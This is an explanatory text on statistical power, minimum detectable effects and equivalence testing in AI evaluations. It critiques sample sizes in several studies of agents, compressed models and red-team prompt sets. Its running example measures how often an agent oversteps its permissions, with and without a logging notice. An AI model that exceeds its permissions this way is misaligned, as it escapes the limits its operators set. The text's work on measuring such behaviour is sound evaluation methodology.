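The MDE formula does not reveal this problem. Asjad lists an MDE of 0.101 for five of the textbook functions, on a scale of how similar the chosen names are to the original ones, but the registered test could not have detected an effect of any size. A team should therefore calculate both the MDE and the smallest p-value its test can produce.

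Asjad extended the study to 12 functions and then to all 25 textbook functions and 20 newly written ones. The variability of the first five textbook functions had implied an MDE of 0.065 for a sample of 12, but the MDE with 12 was 0.133 because the added functions varied more. Five observations are too few to estimate variability when planning a sample. Two comparisons that were significant with 12 functions were no longer significant in the full sets.

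Correcting for multiple tests raises the requirement further. Lamberti's scripts are divided by length into six groups of six. The smallest possible p-value within a group is 0.031, and correcting for six groups raises it to 0.19, so Lamberti reports each group's results without testing them.

The same limit applies to yes-or-no outcomes, except that only the discordant tasks count, meaning those where the two conditions give different results. With 60 paired tasks, an exact test needs at least six discordant ones, all favouring the same condition, to reach significance. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) found that one of its comparisons could not meet this condition. The study examined methods that estimate a model's confidence in an answer and replace the answer when confidence is low. The model's first answers were wrong on only four of 60 maths problems, so even a method that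 corrected all four and left the right answers alone would have produced p = 0.125.

Sethi also calculated the power of the 60-task comparison for improvements of different sizes:

| True improvement | Power with 60 tasks | Tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.1% | 400 |
| 5 points | 7.9% | 157 |
| 10 points | 56.3% | 78 |
| 15 points | 90.3% | 52 |

Detecting a 5-point improvement takes 157 tasks in Sethi's figures but 630 in the running example because the assumed share of discordant tasks differs. Sethi's figures match a model in which no task gets worse, so a 5-point improvement means that exactly 5% of tasks are discordant, and 2.8² × 0.05 ÷ 0.05² = 157. The team with the logging notice expects 20% of tasks to be discordant. For a net change of 5 points, 12.5% would move one way and 7.5% the other, and these opposing changes add noise. The smaller number is appropriate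 only when the intervention cannot make a task worse.

Sethi describes 10 points, or six tasks out of 60, as the minimum detectable effect and calls smaller effects unreachable, but 10 points is the smallest observed difference that could be significant. According to the table, a study has only 56% power to detect a true improvement of 10 points, and a true improvement of 5 points would produce six or more changes by chance in about 8% of studies. For 80% power, the expected number of changes must be about eight, or 13% of the 60 tasks.

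Sethi uses the resolution ratio from Kotawala (2026), which is the planned number of tasks divided by the number needed for 80% power at the effect size of interest. The ratio is 60 ÷ 157, or 0.38, for Sethi's comparison at 5 points, and 60 ÷ 630, or about 0.10, for the study of the logging notice. The MDE is the effect size of interest divided by the square root of the ratio, so in the logging notice study it is just over three times the effect size of interest.

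The logging notice's possible effect is similarly limited, because it can prevent a violation only on tasks where the agent would otherwise commit one. If the agent commits violations on 5% of tasks without the notice, the team can expect violations on three of 60 tasks, and even a notice that prevented all of them would probably not produce a significant result. The team can check whether the rate is this low by running each task once without the notice.

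A sample can also be too small to support a claim of equivalence. If 20% of tasks are discordant and the observed difference is zero, the 90% interval fits inside a margin of 5 points only with at least 217 tasks. With 60 tasks, it would fit only if no more than two were discordant.

### Behaviour that is rare or never appears

Suppose the agent stays within its permissions on all 60 tasks. The simple standard error is then zero, as it was for the identical pairs in Xiao and Yu's study, so the team needs another method. It can calculate how high the true violation rate could be before seeing no violations would be surprising. If the rate is p, the probability of no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3 ÷ n.

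For 60 tasks the limit is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. At 2,000 tasks a month, a test with no violations is therefore compatible with about 100 violations a month, which would use up all the engineers' spare time. To lower the limit to one violation in 1,000 tasks, the team would need 3,000 tasks without a violation. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a 60-task study would have only a 6% chance of observing any violations.

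The n in this rule also counts independent units. In one of Sethi's smaller experiments, two methods had the same outcome in all 90 pairs of episodes. The episodes covered only 26 tasks, so Sethi calculated the limit from 26 and reported that the methods could still differ by up to 10.9 points, where using 90 would have given 3.3 points. A team that runs ten tasks 100 times each without a violation has strong evidence about those ten tasks, but it can conclude only that no more than 26% of tasks in general would be likely to produce a violation in 100 runs.

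Comparing two rare rates takes far more data than putting a limit on one. To detect that a notice halves violations from 0.2% to 0.1%, a team would need about 23,500 tasks, since the discordant share is at most 0.3% and the difference is a tenth of a point:

2.8² × 0.003 ÷ 0.001² = 23,520.

Large differences between common behaviours are much easier to detect. Suppose one agent oversteps its permissions in 30% of runs and another in 6%. The runs of the two agents are separate samples, so their variances add, and the number of runs needed for each agent is:

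2.8² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.24² = about 36.

An exact test would need somewhat more runs. If the second agent's rate were 25%, 5 points lower than the first agent's, the same calculation would give more than 1,200 runs of each agent. Both figures assume independent runs. If all the runs used one scenario, a few dozen runs of each agent would be enough to compare them in that scenario, but would not show how they differ in others.

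## What goes wrong when the threshold is below what the sample can detect

The team with the logging notice cares about a difference of 5 percentage points, but with 60 tasks it can reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. The standard error of its estimate is 5.8 points, so sampling error will often be larger than the effect it wants to find. If the team runs the study anyway, it will probably learn very little about a 5-point effect, and a significant result could mislead it.

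### Missed effects, inflated effects and wrong signs

Suppose the notice really raises violations by 5 points. The study's chance of detecting this is only 14% by the normal approximation, or about 8% with the exact test the team registered. At least six out of seven such studies would therefore miss an effect the team has said matters.

The few studies that find the effect will exaggerate it. To be significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 11.3 points, which is more than twice the true difference of 5. (The exact test's cut-off varies with the number of discordant tasks but is never below 10 points.) Gelman and Carlin (2014) called this a type M (magnitude) error. The table shows how it affects the 60-task study, using the normal approximation.

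| True difference | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 13.5 points | 31% |
| 5 points | 14% | 14.2 points | 2% |
| 10 points | 41% | 15.5 points | Under 0.1% |
| 16 points | 79% | 18.1 points | Almost none |

In a study this small, the average significant estimate is about the same whether the true difference is 1 point or 10. A reader who sees a significant rise of 14 points therefore learns that the notice probably raises violations, but very little about how much.

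The exaggeration can also affect later studies. A second team that planned to detect a 14-point difference would calculate that it needed about 80 tasks, but it would need about 630 to detect the true difference of 5 points.

Gelman and colleagues describe the same problem with an example of a medical pilot study. The pilot suggests that a treatment raises survival by 4 percentage points, but the true benefit is 1 point. Researchers who plan their main study around the pilot's estimate need 16 times as many patients as they think. They will probably find nothing significant, or they may "get lucky" and report a benefit that is much too large. By the usual formula, their study has about an 11% chance of a significant result, and the estimate would have to be at least 2.8 points to be significant.

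The shortfall grows if the researchers also want to know whether the treatment works better when combined with a change in behaviour. Gelman and colleagues suppose that this second effect is half as large and has twice the standard error. The number of patients needed would then rise by another factor of 16, to roughly 250 times the original number. A team that asks whether its notice works better on some kinds of task than others may face a similar problem, even if its sample is large enough for the main comparison.

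Estimates can also point in the wrong direction, which Gelman and Carlin called a type S (sign) error. If the true difference is 5 points, only about 2% of significant estimates have the wrong sign. But most estimates will not be significant, and people may still look at their direction. About 15% of all 60-task studies would show fewer violations with the notice, even though it causes more, and another 8% would show no difference.

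*Better Accuracy for Better Science . . . Through Random Conclusions* (Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2024) compares weak studies with an absurd alternative. Two imagined laboratories run the same experiment, but a software fault in the second randomly swaps the labels "treatment" and "control", so every effect it reports has a random direction. The two laboratories get significant results equally often, because swapping the labels doesn't change the size of the difference.

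When the true effect is large, the second laboratory's errors are easy to spot. But if the true effect is 0.15 standard deviations and each group has 45 people, the second laboratory's average squared error is only 1.5 times the first's. Telling the two laboratories apart reliably would take at least 54 studies from each.

For two separate groups, the ratio of the errors is 1 + (true effect / standard error)². With a true effect of 5 points and a standard error of 5.8, the ratio would be about 1.75. Davis-Stober and colleagues suggest a minimum of 3, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They also calculate that a study needs more than 92% power before its confidence interval can be expected to exclude ratios below 3. The conventional 80% is therefore a fairly modest standard for estimating the size of an effect, and the 60-task study is far below it.

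### Why the study can't show that the effect is negligible

Suppose instead that the notice has no effect. The 90% interval still extends about 9.5 points on either side of the estimate, so the team can't conclude the effect is negligible unless almost no tasks are discordant.

The interval will be narrow enough only if two or fewer tasks are discordant. If the team's forecast of 20% discordant tasks is right, the chance of that happening is about 1 in 5,000. Even then, the formula would be unreliable, because it uses a normal curve to describe one or two events.

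The next table applies the team's registered rules to several possible true effects, again using the normal approximation. Significant results would be rarer under the exact test when the true effect is small.

| True difference | An effect that matters | An effect that may or may not matter | A negligible effect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1% | 4% | 0% | 95% |
| 5 points | 5% | 9% | 0% | 86% |
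| 10 points | 22% | 19% | 0% | 59% |
| 16 points | 60% | 19% | 0% | 21% |

"Inconclusive" is the most likely verdict for any true difference below about 13 points. The team can predict this before running any tasks. If the notice has no effect, any conclusive verdict would be wrong.

### What the locked threshold still does

A threshold is supposed to let a prediction fail. But a team that predicts an effect of at least 5 points and tests it on 60 tasks faces almost no risk that the prediction will fail, even if it locks the threshold in a public registry. A significant result would support the prediction. After any null result, the team could say that the 5-point effect is real and the sample was too small to find it, and the data would not contradict this.

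A prediction in one direction is slightly easier to refute. Suppose the team predicted that the notice would cut violations by at least 5 points. The data would rule this out if the lower end of the 90% interval were above −5, which requires an observed rise of at least 4.5 points. If the notice has no effect, about 22% of studies would find such a rise by chance.

The threshold still stops a team that hopes to find no effect from reporting only "no significant difference" and letting readers conclude that the notice is harmless. The team has to admit that the data are compatible with an effect it has called important. The threshold also stops the team from treating every significant result as an effect that matters.

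Researchers who study language models can mistake a null result for evidence of no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues studied how rewording an instruction affects models that grade other models. They first tested three of these judges, all from one vendor, and reported no effect when the judges assessed factual accuracy. With more judges, they found that rewording reduced consistency on that task by 5.7 percentage points, nearly three times the threshold they later declared. The new judges may be more sensitive to wording, so sample size may not explain the whole change. Either way, the first result was a poor basis for concluding that wording doesn't matter.

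Some researchers compare the minimum detectable effect (MDE) with the effect they observed rather than with a threshold. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) describes a pilot on how stored memories change when they pass between language models. A step meant to remove ambiguity changed the drift score by 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033. The MDE was about 0.033, three to four times the observed change. The paper sensibly concludes that the pilot cannot distinguish a small effect from no effect.

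But the ratio adds almost no information beyond the p-value, because every non-significant estimate is smaller than the MDE. Bellibatlu and colleagues classify judges' results as underpowered in the same way, 10 of 24 for factual accuracy and 13 of 24 for relevance. Some of those judges may have had enough data to rule out a large effect.

A threshold makes the comparison informative. If a change of 0.02 in the drift score would matter, the memory pilot is inconclusive, because its interval includes changes that large. If only changes of 0.05 or more matter, the same data, with the same minimum detectable effect (MDE), rule them out.

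### An agent study designed to find the direction

The gap also appears in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), a detailed plan for an experiment to test why agents fail on long tasks. One possible cause is that an agent's earlier mistakes remain in its history and mislead it. The experiment would pause an agent partway through a task, save the state of its environment, and let it continue from there with different versions of its history. One version would keep the agent's mistakes, another would have them corrected, and others would contain another agent's mistakes or artificial ones.

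Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not run this experiment. The main part of the plan uses 288 saved states from 144 tasks, with three runs for each version of the history. This gives 864 runs per version, or six per task. Runs on the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so they estimate that the 864 runs are equivalent to only 400 to 550 independent ones. The resulting standard error is 3.0 to 3.5 points, and the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is about 8 to 10 points.

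The plan also includes equivalence tests, with a margin of 5 points, to check whether another agent's mistakes, or artificial ones, do as much damage as the agent's own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp state that the design has enough power to find the direction of the main effects, but not to test the 5-point margins. However, it has enough power to find the direction only if the effects are large. If a true effect is 5 points, the study has roughly a 30% to 38% chance of a significant result.

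An earlier draft by Pakhomov and Nijkamp gave the minimum detectable effect (MDE) as 4–5 points, which would have made the margins look feasible. They write that this figure does not follow from their formula. They also corrected the MDEs for two smaller experiments, of 36 to 48 states each, from 8–12 points to at least 20.

The corrected formula assumes that two runs from the same saved state are no more alike than runs from different states. If they are more alike, pairing them reduces the noise by an amount that depends on the agent and the tasks.

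A correlation of about 0.75 would halve the minimum detectable effect and return it to the 4 or 5 points of the earlier draft. Pakhomov and Nijkamp plan to measure the correlation in a pilot, and they note that it could also increase the standard error.

Without that help, they estimate that the 5-point margins require about 1,500 effective pairs. The figure depends on which test they have in mind. If the agent succeeds on half of its runs, the number needed to detect a 5-point difference with 80% power is:

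2.8² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 1,568.

With a success rate of 40% or 60%, it is 1,505, so 1,500 is about right for detecting a difference. But the margins belong to equivalence tests, which have a larger multiplier:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = about 1,710.

With 1,500 pairs, an equivalence test would have about 73% power if the true difference were zero. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would need about 3,400 pairs for 80% power. The estimate of 1,500 is therefore somewhat low, though much closer to the number needed than the planned sample of 400 to 550.

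At the planned size, the 90% interval would extend 4.9 to 5.8 points on either side of the estimate. The equivalence tests would have at most about a 4% chance of passing, even if the two kinds of mistake did exactly the same damage. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list the pattern of results that would support each explanation. For the explanation that agents respond differently to mistakes labelled as their own, the pattern includes failed equivalence tests. Since those tests would fail almost every time, their failure would be almost no evidence for that explanation. Support would have to come from the rest of the pattern, a large effect from changing only the label.

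Another threshold in the plan is even harder to reach. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would conclude that mistakes in the history explain less than half of an agent's decline over a long task only if the upper end of a 95% interval is below 0.5. They expect the interval to extend about 0.55 either side of the estimate, so the estimated share would have to be below −0.05, which would mean that the mistakes appeared to reduce the decline. They recognize that the interval is too wide and treat this measure as secondary.

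### A narrow shortfall in the PRIME study

Khosravi and Huo came much closer to having enough data. In their study of whether guidance helps an agent check records, the threshold was 6.16 points on a 100-point scale. They had registered a requirement that the equivalence test have 80% power if guidance made no difference, but the calculated power was 70.8%. They drew no conclusion about equivalence, as they had decided in advance to do if power fell short.

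A power of 70.8% implies, by the normal formula, a standard error of about 2.3 points and an MDE of about 6.4, only 4% above the threshold. Either about 18% more groups of related tasks or a threshold of 6.7 points would have raised the power to 80%, but Khosravi and Huo kept the original threshold.

The study's rule had a drawback, which shows in its results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, tested under eight combinations of task type and budget. Guidance raised the model's score by only 0.6 to 3.1 points, and every 95% interval ended below 6.16. If the intervals are roughly symmetrical, all eight lie within the margin, so an ordinary equivalence test would have classed every gain as negligible.

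The shortfall in power would not have invalidated that verdict, because the test's 5% limit on false claims applies at any power. Low power does raise the share of positive verdicts that are false, but the difference between 71% and 80% is too small to matter much here. The rule protected Khosravi and Huo from any suspicion that they had changed their standards after seeing the results. It also kept them from stating a useful finding, although readers can see it in the intervals.

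### Large samples without thresholds

The opposite problem is common in research on compressing language models, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely or removing some of them to make the model cheaper to run. Developers often claim that compression barely reduces accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 17 such claims from research papers, model documentation and vendors' pages, and later excluded one as ineligible.

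None of the remaining 16 sources had stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured afterwards. Singh therefore applied a margin of 2 percentage points, registered before the audit. Singh could not assess five claims, in some cases because the only evidence was an image of a chart.

For the other 11, Singh divided the smallest difference each evaluation could detect (its MDE) by the 2-point margin. Ten evaluations had ratios between 0.15 and 0.45 and were large enough to support their claims. The eleventh, in the paper on GPTQ, a compression method, used 1,838 questions and had an MDE of 2.36 points, a ratio of 1.18. Singh classed it as borderline because the result depended on the share of questions on which the two models disagreed. No source reported that share, so Singh estimated it from similar models.

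Singh's formula for the required sample contains an error, but correcting it barely changes how many evaluations are large enough. The formula is meant to give 80% power when the true difference is zero, but it adds 0.84 standard errors to the cut-off, and an equivalence test needs 1.28. The actual power is about 60%, and the correct sample sizes are about 39% larger. Ten evaluations are still large enough after the correction. The GPTQ paper now falls short even with a favourable estimate of the disagreement, because it would need about 1,890 questions.

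| Study | Threshold | MDE | MDE ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging notice, 60 tasks | 5 points | 16 points | 3.2 |
| Pakhomov and Nijkamp, main experiment | 5 points | 8 to 10 points | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Singh's audit, GPTQ paper | 2 points | 2.4 points | 1.18 |
| Khosravi and Huo | 6.16 points | About 6.4 points | 1.04 |
| Singh's audit, ten other claims | 2 points | 0.3 to 0.9 points | 0.15 to 0.45 |

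The evaluations of compressed models did well in Singh's count because exam questions are easy to get in large numbers. The ten adequate evaluations used between 12,410 and 42,701 questions, whereas many agent studies have a few dozen tasks. We therefore can't infer much about agent studies from this count, and there appears to be no comparable count for them. Singh's count also treats each claim as a whole. Most of the large totals combine several exams, so an evaluation could establish that average accuracy hardly changed without detecting a loss on one exam.

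Smaller comparisons of compressed models are much less conclusive. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, many of which cover a single exam subject. With a 2-point margin, 69% of the comparisons involving older models showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. For a newer group from one vendor, the figure was 78%.

In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy. One of these comparisons used 198 geography questions, and compression turned 17% of the answers from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. A model card could truthfully report no change in accuracy, but the 90% interval for the change extends almost 7 points either side of zero.

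Tests of rare harmful behaviour have a similar problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts for testing the safety of language models. If a model gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts, and a new version halves that rate, the chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 15% with 250 prompts to 59% with 2,100. A one-sided test would need about 3,680 prompts for each version to reach 80%.

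That calculation treats the two models' responses as separate samples. If both models receive the same prompts and the new version does no worse on any of them, the paired formula requires about 1,240 prompts. The largest of the eight sets would then be large enough, but the two most widely cited, AdvBench with 520 prompts and HarmBench with 400, would still be too small.

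## What to do about a threshold the sample cannot reach

A team with a 5-point threshold and a sample that can detect only differences of 16 points or more can change the design, pool its data with other results, narrow its claim, change the threshold, or not run the study. It should consider these options in roughly that order. A better design still answers the original question, while the other options usually give up part of it.

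### Change the design

| Change | Cost | Main risk | Effect in the 60-task example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add tasks | Writing and checking about 625 tasks | The new tasks are near-copies of the old ones | 685 tasks can detect a 5-point difference or rule one out |
| Pair the conditions | Two runs of each task | The first run affects the second | Already done; without pairing, the MDE would be about 20 points |
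| Use a graded outcome | A scoring scheme and a new threshold | The new outcome is noisier or less relevant | In a favourable case, equivalent to an MDE of about 11 points |
| Adjust for task difficulty | Rating every task beforehand | Choosing the adjustment after seeing results | About 14 points if the ratings explain 30% of the variance |
| Test fewer conditions | Some questions go unanswered | Dropping the condition that mattered | None, because there are only two |
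| Plan early looks | A stricter cut-off at each look | Early stopping exaggerates the effect | None at 60 tasks; saves runs in a larger study |
| Re-estimate the sample size | An uncertain budget | Someone sees the direction of the effect | 310 tasks if 10% are discordant, 940 if 30% are |

Adding tasks is the most reliable remedy, but it often takes the most work. If each task takes an hour to write and check, the team would spend 625 hours to protect a plan with 100 spare hours a month. If the team instead generated 690 variants of 12 scenarios from templates, with the same correlation of 0.1 as in the earlier example, they would carry only about as much information as 104 independent tasks and give an MDE of about 12 points. Even an unlimited number of variants would carry only as much information as 120 independent tasks.

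With pairing, the team needs 630 tasks in total to detect a 5-point difference. If it used different tasks for each condition, and the agent overstepped its permissions on about 20% of them, it would need about 1,000 tasks per condition. The saving from pairing depends on the agent behaving similarly on both attempts at a task. If the two outcomes were unrelated, they would differ on 32% of tasks and pairing would not improve precision. Each run also has to start from a fresh copy of the environment so that one run cannot affect the other.

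A graded outcome can capture information that a yes-or-no outcome discards. Suppose a grader scores how far the agent strayed from its instructions, the scores follow a normal curve, and violations are the worst 20%. If the notice shifts all the scores slightly, the yes-or-no record keeps only about half of the information about that shift:

0.28² ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.49.

Here 0.28 is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. The graded study would therefore need about half as many tasks, or fewer if the paired scores are closely related. But the team would need a new threshold, because 5 percentage points has no meaning on the grader's scale.

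Other graded outcomes make the problem worse. The team might measure repair time directly, because it is closer to what the team cares about and is the source of the threshold (100 hours over 2,000 tasks is 3 minutes per task). Suppose repairs take an hour on average, with a standard deviation of an hour, and the agent oversteps in both runs on a tenth of tasks. The differences in repair time would then have three times the variance of the yes-or-no differences, and the team would need about 1,900 tasks to detect an average difference of 3 minutes.

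Adjusting for difficulty helps most when the conditions use different tasks. In a paired design, each task's difficulty largely cancels out, so the team would need to predict which tasks the notice affects. A rating of how strongly each task tempts the agent might predict that, but to reduce the minimum detectable effect to 5 points with 60 tasks, the ratings would have to explain about 90% of the variance in the differences between conditions.

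Testing fewer conditions saves runs and reduces the correction for multiple tests. Suppose the team had planned to compare three wordings of the notice with no notice on 60 tasks, which takes 240 runs. Correcting for three comparisons would raise the MDE to 18.7 points. If it tested one wording on 120 tasks, the same 240 runs would give an MDE of 11.4 points. This only works if the team has another 60 tasks or can write them.

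In a sequential design, the team analyses the data at planned points and stops early if the result is clear. It has to register the number of analyses and use a stricter cut-off, because testing twice at the usual 5% level raises the false-positive rate to about 8%, and testing five times raises it to about 14%. The O'Brien-Fleming plan, a standard plan, requires an estimate at least 2.80 standard errors from zero halfway through, or at least 1.98 at the end, when there are two analyses.

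With a maximum of 690 tasks, the study would stop at the halfway look 93% of the time if the true difference were 10 points, but only 24% of the time if it were 5. If 20% of tasks are discordant, the corresponding plan for the equivalence test can't stop halfway, because the interval would still be too wide. A sequential design therefore suits a team that can run the full sample but would like to use fewer tasks, and it doesn't help a team that can never run more than 60.

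The team can also start without knowing exactly how many tasks it needs. The required number is proportional to the discordant share, so a script could count the discordant tasks among the first 60 and report only the total. The script must not reveal how many tasks differed in each direction. If the notice has no effect, each discordant task is equally likely to differ in either direction, whatever the total, so using the total to set the sample size does not bias the exact test.

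The team should register the sample-size formula and a maximum sample beforehand. It should also plan a second count of discordant tasks later in the study, because if 12 of the first 60 tasks were discordant, the required sample could still be anywhere from about 370 to 1,000 tasks.

### Pool across models or scenarios

Pooling can greatly reduce the MDE without adding tasks, as in *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), which tested whether emotional stories sway language models that apply fixed rules. Eight models acted as loan underwriters, triage nurses and officers who hear grade appeals. In one scenario, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 when the minimum is 680. The models saw the application with either a story of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length. Neither changes the credit score, so the right answer is to refuse the loan in both cases.

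With 20 runs per condition, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 44 points. Chun and Elkins also pooled 14,618 runs across all the models and nine scenarios. They give the pooled MDE as 2.2 points in the text but 1.6 points in a graph caption. Their formula gives 2.2 if the runs are divided equally between the two conditions, and 1.6 if 14,618 is entered as the size of each condition, so 2.2 is the correct figure by that formula.

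The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but they are repeats of nine scenarios on eight models, and a model usually makes the same decision each time it sees a scenario. This could make the formula's answer too high or too low. The formula doesn't account for the advantage of using the same scenarios in both conditions, which cancels out differences in how often models approve each one. It also doesn't account for the possibility that emotional stories have more influence in some scenarios than in others.

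A rough check is to treat each scenario as one observation. The average shifts in the nine scenarios range from −3.1 to 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. With the larger multiplier needed for nine observations, about 3.2, the MDE is:

3.2 × 1.2 ÷ √9 = about 1.3 points.

The pooled figure of 2.2 points is therefore not too optimistic for the average shift over scenarios like these. But nine scenarios are too few to show much about exceptions. Even if stories sway the models in none of the nine, they could do so in up to 28% of similar scenarios, by the same calculation that gives an upper limit for behaviour that never appears.

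The pooled estimate answers a narrower question than its precision suggests. Chun and Elkins treated shifts of up to 3 points as negligible, based on tolerances in lending, triage and grading. The pooled shift was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.4, so the average over these models and scenarios is negligible. A bank that uses one model needs the result for that model. For Mistral-7B, the interval runs from −4.5 to −0.5, so its shift may or may not matter. (More of its responses were missing in the neutral condition, which could explain the shift.)

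An average can also hide a large effect. In five further scenarios about immigration, the pooled shift was 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1, well within the margin. But Llama-3-8B shifted by 6.1 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.7, entirely beyond the margin. It is one of eight models with about the same number of runs, so it contributes 6.1 ÷ 8, or nearly 0.8 points, to the average, which is almost all of the pooled shift. A reader who saw only the pooled result would conclude that Llama-3-8B was safe to use for these decisions.

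Chun and Elkins rely mainly on a Bayes factor to argue that there is no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, here no effect and an effect about as large as the one found in people. Theirs favours no effect by 18.7 to 1. It rises from 6.2 to 62.5 as the assumed effects become larger, because the data fit large effects poorly. This is good evidence that emotional stories sway these models less than they sway people. But the Bayes factor does not show whether a shift exceeds 3 points, so it can't replace a test against the threshold.

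In the 60-task example, the team could run its tasks on ten agents. The MDE for the average effect would be about 5.1 points at best, and higher if the notice tends to affect the same tasks in every agent. The average effect would be useful to a team deciding whether to include the notice in all its future tests, but this team will deploy one agent and can't assume that the average applies to it. Pooling over scenarios adds nothing, because the estimate from the 60 tasks is already an average over the situations they contain.

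### Narrow the claim

If the team can't improve the design enough, it can keep the 5-point threshold but register only a test for large effects, and state that the study will probably not settle whether smaller ones exist. For the logging notice, the team could state in the plan that the study has about 80% power to detect a 16-point difference and almost no chance of showing that the difference is below 5 points. This requires no extra resources, but readers may forget the limitation when they see a non-significant result.

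The claim is more useful if the team links it to another decision. Suppose the team would cancel the deployment if its tests mispredicted the workload by 400 hours a month (20 points). A 60-task study has a 93% chance of ruling out a 20-point difference if the notice has no effect, and an 83% chance if the true difference is 5 points. The team could therefore use the study to decide whether the notice is a reason to cancel the deployment, but not whether to hire another engineer. The plan should list both thresholds and specify which one the study can test.

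Testing only one direction reduces the required sample from 88 people per group to 70 in an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. In the logging study, it would reduce the number of tasks needed for a 5-point margin from 685 to 495, but the team needs to test both directions.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) show how to plan for an inconclusive result. A harness is everything around a fixed model that affects its score, including the prompt, the limit on text and the program that reads its answers. They tested whether elaborate harnesses beat simple settings, such as turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning. They set both the smallest difference that matters and the margin for "not meaningfully worse" at 5 points, and included "inconclusive" as a possible verdict in their rules.

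Their rules also exclude tests that could not reach the threshold. One hypothesis was that a different limit on reasoning would reduce the share of answers that get cut off by at least 5 points. If fewer than 5% of answers were cut off before the change, they would record "no room" instead of a failure. For another hypothesis, about deliberate errors in the evaluation such as including the correct answer in the prompt, they would test an error only if it could change the score by more than 5 points. The logging team could adopt a similar rule and record "no room for a reduction" if the agent, without the notice, oversteps on fewer than 5% of tasks.

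One of Xu and Chen's results shows why a plan needs to allow for an inconclusive verdict. They compared turning off reasoning with a harness that lets the model reason and asks again without reasoning if the model runs out of space. On 527 school maths problems, turning off reasoning lowered the accuracy of a small model, SmolLM3-3B, by 8.9 points, with an interval from 5.3 to 12.9. The loss counted as meaningful because the whole interval was above the 5-point threshold. On a separate set of 264 problems, the result was inconclusive. With half the sample, the interval would have included losses below 5 points even if the measured loss had been the same.

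Testing many hypotheses widens the intervals. For a group of nine tests, Xu and Chen used 99.44% intervals instead of 95% to limit the chance of any false verdict in the group. Those intervals are about 41% wider, so making them as narrow as the interval for a single test would take twice as many questions. A team with a small sample should therefore choose one or two main tests and label the others as exploratory.

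### Change the threshold

A team could also raise its threshold to the smallest effect its sample can reliably test. Lakens argued for a version of this in a 2017 article, *Equivalence tests*. Psychological theories rarely specify the smallest effect they predict, and researchers often have no practical basis for choosing a threshold, but they do have a limit on how many people they are willing to recruit. With 100 people per group, for instance, they can reliably test only for effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Lakens reasons that by accepting this limit, they have implicitly decided that smaller effects are not worth recruiting more people to study.

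This approach gives researchers a starting point when they have nothing better, and a very wide margin makes it obvious that a small study can rule out only very large effects. Researchers who care about smaller effects can run larger studies. Lakens also hoped that using equivalence tests would encourage researchers to discuss which effects matter and eventually arrive at better thresholds.

The objection to basing a threshold on resources is that it no longer reflects which effects matter. For the logging notice, the equivalence test needs a margin of about 17 points to reach 80% power with 60 tasks, and 34 points with 15 tasks. If the notice had no effect, both studies would have an 80% chance of finding the difference negligible, although the smaller study provides much weaker evidence. A 17-point difference would also require 340 hours a month from the engineers, which they don't have.

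In the article, Lakens warns that such a margin does not show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone, and asks researchers to state the margin in the abstract whenever they claim equivalence. The later textbook chapter describes the result as an answer to a question about resources. Researchers who rule out effects large enough for their field's usual samples to detect have learned that the field needs larger samples to study the effect, even if it is interesting.

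Lakens proposed resource-based margins only for cases where a threshold has no theoretical or practical basis. The logging team has a practical basis, its engineers' spare time, so the argument does not apply to it. A team without such a basis can use a resource-based margin if it labels the margin that way. It should write "we can rule out differences above 17 points" and avoid the word "negligible".

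A team can still have a good reason to change its threshold, but the reason should hold even if the budget were unlimited. Suppose the company hires two more engineers, so the spare time increases from 100 to 300 hours a month. The threshold rises to 15 points, and would do so even if the team had 10,000 tasks. "A 5-point margin would leave the study underpowered" is not a good reason, because it would no longer apply with 10,000 tasks. Yuan's 5-point margin for accuracy after training meets this standard only in part, since Yuan chose it partly to give the statistical test high power.

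The team could also change the deployment. If it started with 600 tasks a month instead of 2,000, the threshold would be:

100 hours ÷ (600 tasks × 1 hour) = 0.167, or 16.7 points.

The 60-task study has about 80% power to detect a difference that large, and almost as much power to rule it out if the notice has no effect. The launch would be slower, but the team would learn how often the agent oversteps in real use before expanding to 2,000 tasks, when the threshold would return to 5 points. A team should record any change like this in the plan before the first run, along with the old threshold and the reason for replacing it.

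### Run a small study, or none

Sometimes the best option is not to run the study. The logging team could remove the notice from its tests so that the tests match the deployment. It would not learn what the notice does, but its staffing plan would no longer depend on the answer. If the notice has to stay, the team could plan for a larger workload until it has better evidence.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether studies this small are worth running. Critics point out that most will be inconclusive and that those that reach significance will exaggerate the effect. People may also act on the estimate while ignoring its interval. In medicine, critics add that an uninformative trial exposes patients to risk for little benefit.

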